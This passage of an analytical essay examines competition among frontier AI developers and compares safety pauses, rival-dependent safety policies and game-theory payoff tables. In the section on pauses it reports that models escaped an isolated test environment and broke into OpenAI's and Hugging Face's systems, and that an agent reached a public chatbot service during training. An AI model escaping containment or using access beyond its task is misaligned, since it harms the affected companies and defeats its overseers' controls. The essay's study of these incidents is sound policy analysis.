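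Qiu and colleagues compared their theory with nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Stronger entrants did roughly 50 percent more creative work than weaker ones and about the same amount of mechanical work. The entrants were people, and they competed before ChatGPT appeared. Every script came from a contest, so the data can't show how the same people would have worked without rivals.

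In Qiu and colleagues' model, giving top performers a larger share of the rewards reduces gaming. In the race models, however, a larger gap between winning and losing makes developers less careful about safety. Prizes that make scores more reliable could therefore also make systems more dangerous.

OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Perplexity and other tests would set thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Such thresholds would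 give developers a new reason to game the measure, since a company close to a threshold would benefit from looking less capable than it was.

### Whether care slows a developer down

Some precautions reduce performance. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models, and the expansion took up roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run them, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

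Other precautions help a developer compete. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, keeps criminals from misusing it and rivals from copying it. The race models leave out precautions of this kind.

A reputation for safety can also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because companies compete for talent. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers "sometimes" have a similar effect, which is only weak evidence that they pay for safety.

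The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has two doubts about this. Job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. More seriously, he argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a poor bargain if even the best company's safety is inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Competition for staff can therefore both raise safety standards and shorten the time available to meet them.

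### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish policies for managing catastrophic risks, and three of these policies refer to what rivals do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

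Anthropic's policy has changed more. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that, it said, "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

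The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 makes three promises that depend on rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
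| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first case, Anthropic would behave like the leader in the 2013 model, which uses its lead to take more care over safety. But the table contains no promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and an earlier revision in April made clear that it remained free to pause. The second promise also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could keep it from taking effect.

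Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, states that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." The September 2025 version contains the same clause. When it announced the version before that, Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point about security, which it called a "collective-action problem." The clause gives a reason for taking less care when others are careless, but doesn't say that Google DeepMind will do so.

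Anthropic defends its change of policy by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Polborn's model rests on a similar assumption, that the overall risk depends only on the least careful developer. The argument is weaker if the risks at each company are independent. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If one of them halves its risk, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 19 to 14.5 percent, even if the other changes nothing.

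### What their leaders say

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this "would be better for the world," but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

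These statements cost nothing to make, and they fit almost every contest model, including that of the two bakeries.

In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei proposed a more specific plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Leaders of rival companies supported pacing, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it.

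Amodei's second essay, from November, gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic offers alone and how much it would accept if its rivals were bound too. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Contest theory predicts a gap like this, because a developer loses ground to its rivals only if it waits alone. The proposed law would also be easier to enforce than Anthropic's own rule, since the company itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

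### Pauses and delayed models

OpenAI has paused training at least twice. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

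In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said came "at a real competitive cost." InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

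Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In November, he announced that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

These delays contradict the simplest picture of a race to the bottom, in which evenly matched developers drop every precaution. They fit better with models in which luck matters. Under Gan's formula, a laboratory that arrives six weeks after two rivals has a 31 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. A developer that is still racing could accept that loss for a moderate gain in safety. A four-month delay would lower its chance to 27 percent, so holding Mythos back is stronger evidence of restraint, provided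 that it also delayed later models.

There are reasons to discount Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic released major models in September and November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei says these will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time.

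The delay also comes during rapid progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all of this work for six weeks, it would make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did the year before.

### Other reasons for caution

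Developers may have been protecting themselves, since a model that breaks into its own company's systems is a problem for the company even if it endangers no one else. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it was delaying pretraining to protect its weights from theft, and preventing theft would also help it keep its lead. Amodei's essay gives a second reason, which is to improve alignment, or how well a model behaves as people intend.

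Regulation may also have contributed. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI, so it has legal reasons to take its safety procedures seriously. But the first company policies came before these laws, and GovAI describes those policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Regulation therefore can't fully explain why companies adopted their policies. Companies may still have hoped to influence future laws or avoid stricter ones.

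Reputation is the hardest explanation to rule out, since a company gains from looking careful only if people hear about it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay, but this is weak evidence that investors rewarded its caution. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, and Amodei's essay covered much more than the delay. The rise does suggest that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

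All of these motives can reduce the cost of safety to a developer without making the developer care about the harm it could do to others. They are least likely to help with precautions that are expensive, hard for outsiders to see and mainly useful to people outside the company.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Critics reply that the comparison fails if developers fear disaster enough.

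Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a developer, losing is worth −1 and a disaster is worth −9. If neither developer races, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning unless there is a disaster. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| Risk of disaster | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, from the winner's system only | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
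| 20%, from the winner's system only | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 |
| 20% from each developer that races | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −3.24 |

At a risk of 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the winner's system carries a 20 percent risk, each developer does best by doing the same as its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Stopping together and racing together are both Nash equilibria in this game. If each racing developer adds a separate 20 percent risk, a developer does better by stopping even if its rival continues.

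If a disaster is C times as bad as winning is good, stopping together becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + C), which is 10 percent when C is 9 and 1 percent when C is 99. Fudenberg and Koh likewise describe stopping a highly dangerous race as a problem of coordination rather than competition.

However, developers may think the risk is too low for this argument to apply. Amodei rejects stopping altogether, because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So he could accept the logic of the stag hunt and still race. Optimism about one's own precautions has the same effect, as in Tan's model.

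Another reply, which also fits Tan's model, is that leaving the race does not reduce the danger if the rival goes ahead anyway. Stopping alone makes sense only if each additional racer adds to the risk, as in the last row of the table. With these payoffs, each racer's own risk must also exceed about 11 percent. Anthropic's policy relies on the opposite view, that a careful developer's withdrawal could make the world less safe.

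Even in a stag hunt, developers need to trust each other. With a 20 percent risk from the winner's system, a developer should stop only if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will stop too. At a risk of 11 percent, the required chance is 90 percent. Fear of a hostile winner also raises the required chance. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, it would rise from 44 to 71 percent at the 20 percent risk. The game would still not be a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement would depend much more on inspections.

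The developers' conduct fits the stag hunt best, though not closely. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals makes sense only for a company that would rather stop with others than race ahead of them. But the promise covers a situation that has not yet arisen, and Tech Trenches wrote that an earlier pledge, which depended on every rival, "never has to be kept." The pauses so far have been short and partial, so they do not show that any developer would leave the race while its rivals continued.

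### What a comparison would require

Every leading developer has rivals, so nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without them. It might have paused for two months instead of two weeks, or it might have avoided the July incident. It might also have paused for the same two weeks, because that was all it needed to fix the problem. The public record is also selective, since companies have more reason to announce a pause than a skipped test.

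Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how long the same company tests its models when it is clearly ahead and when a rival is about to release something similar, much as Hill and Stein compared the same scientists' work on different proteins. A rival's surprise release would be a better test, because it would change the competition without changing the model under development. If the company then shortened its planned testing, rivalry would be the likely cause.

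Such a study would need records of planned safety tests and release dates, made before the rival's announcement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could keep these records if the company allowed it, and the White House Accord encourages similar steps at other companies. Evaluators who recorded only final test results would miss the tests that a company planned and then dropped.
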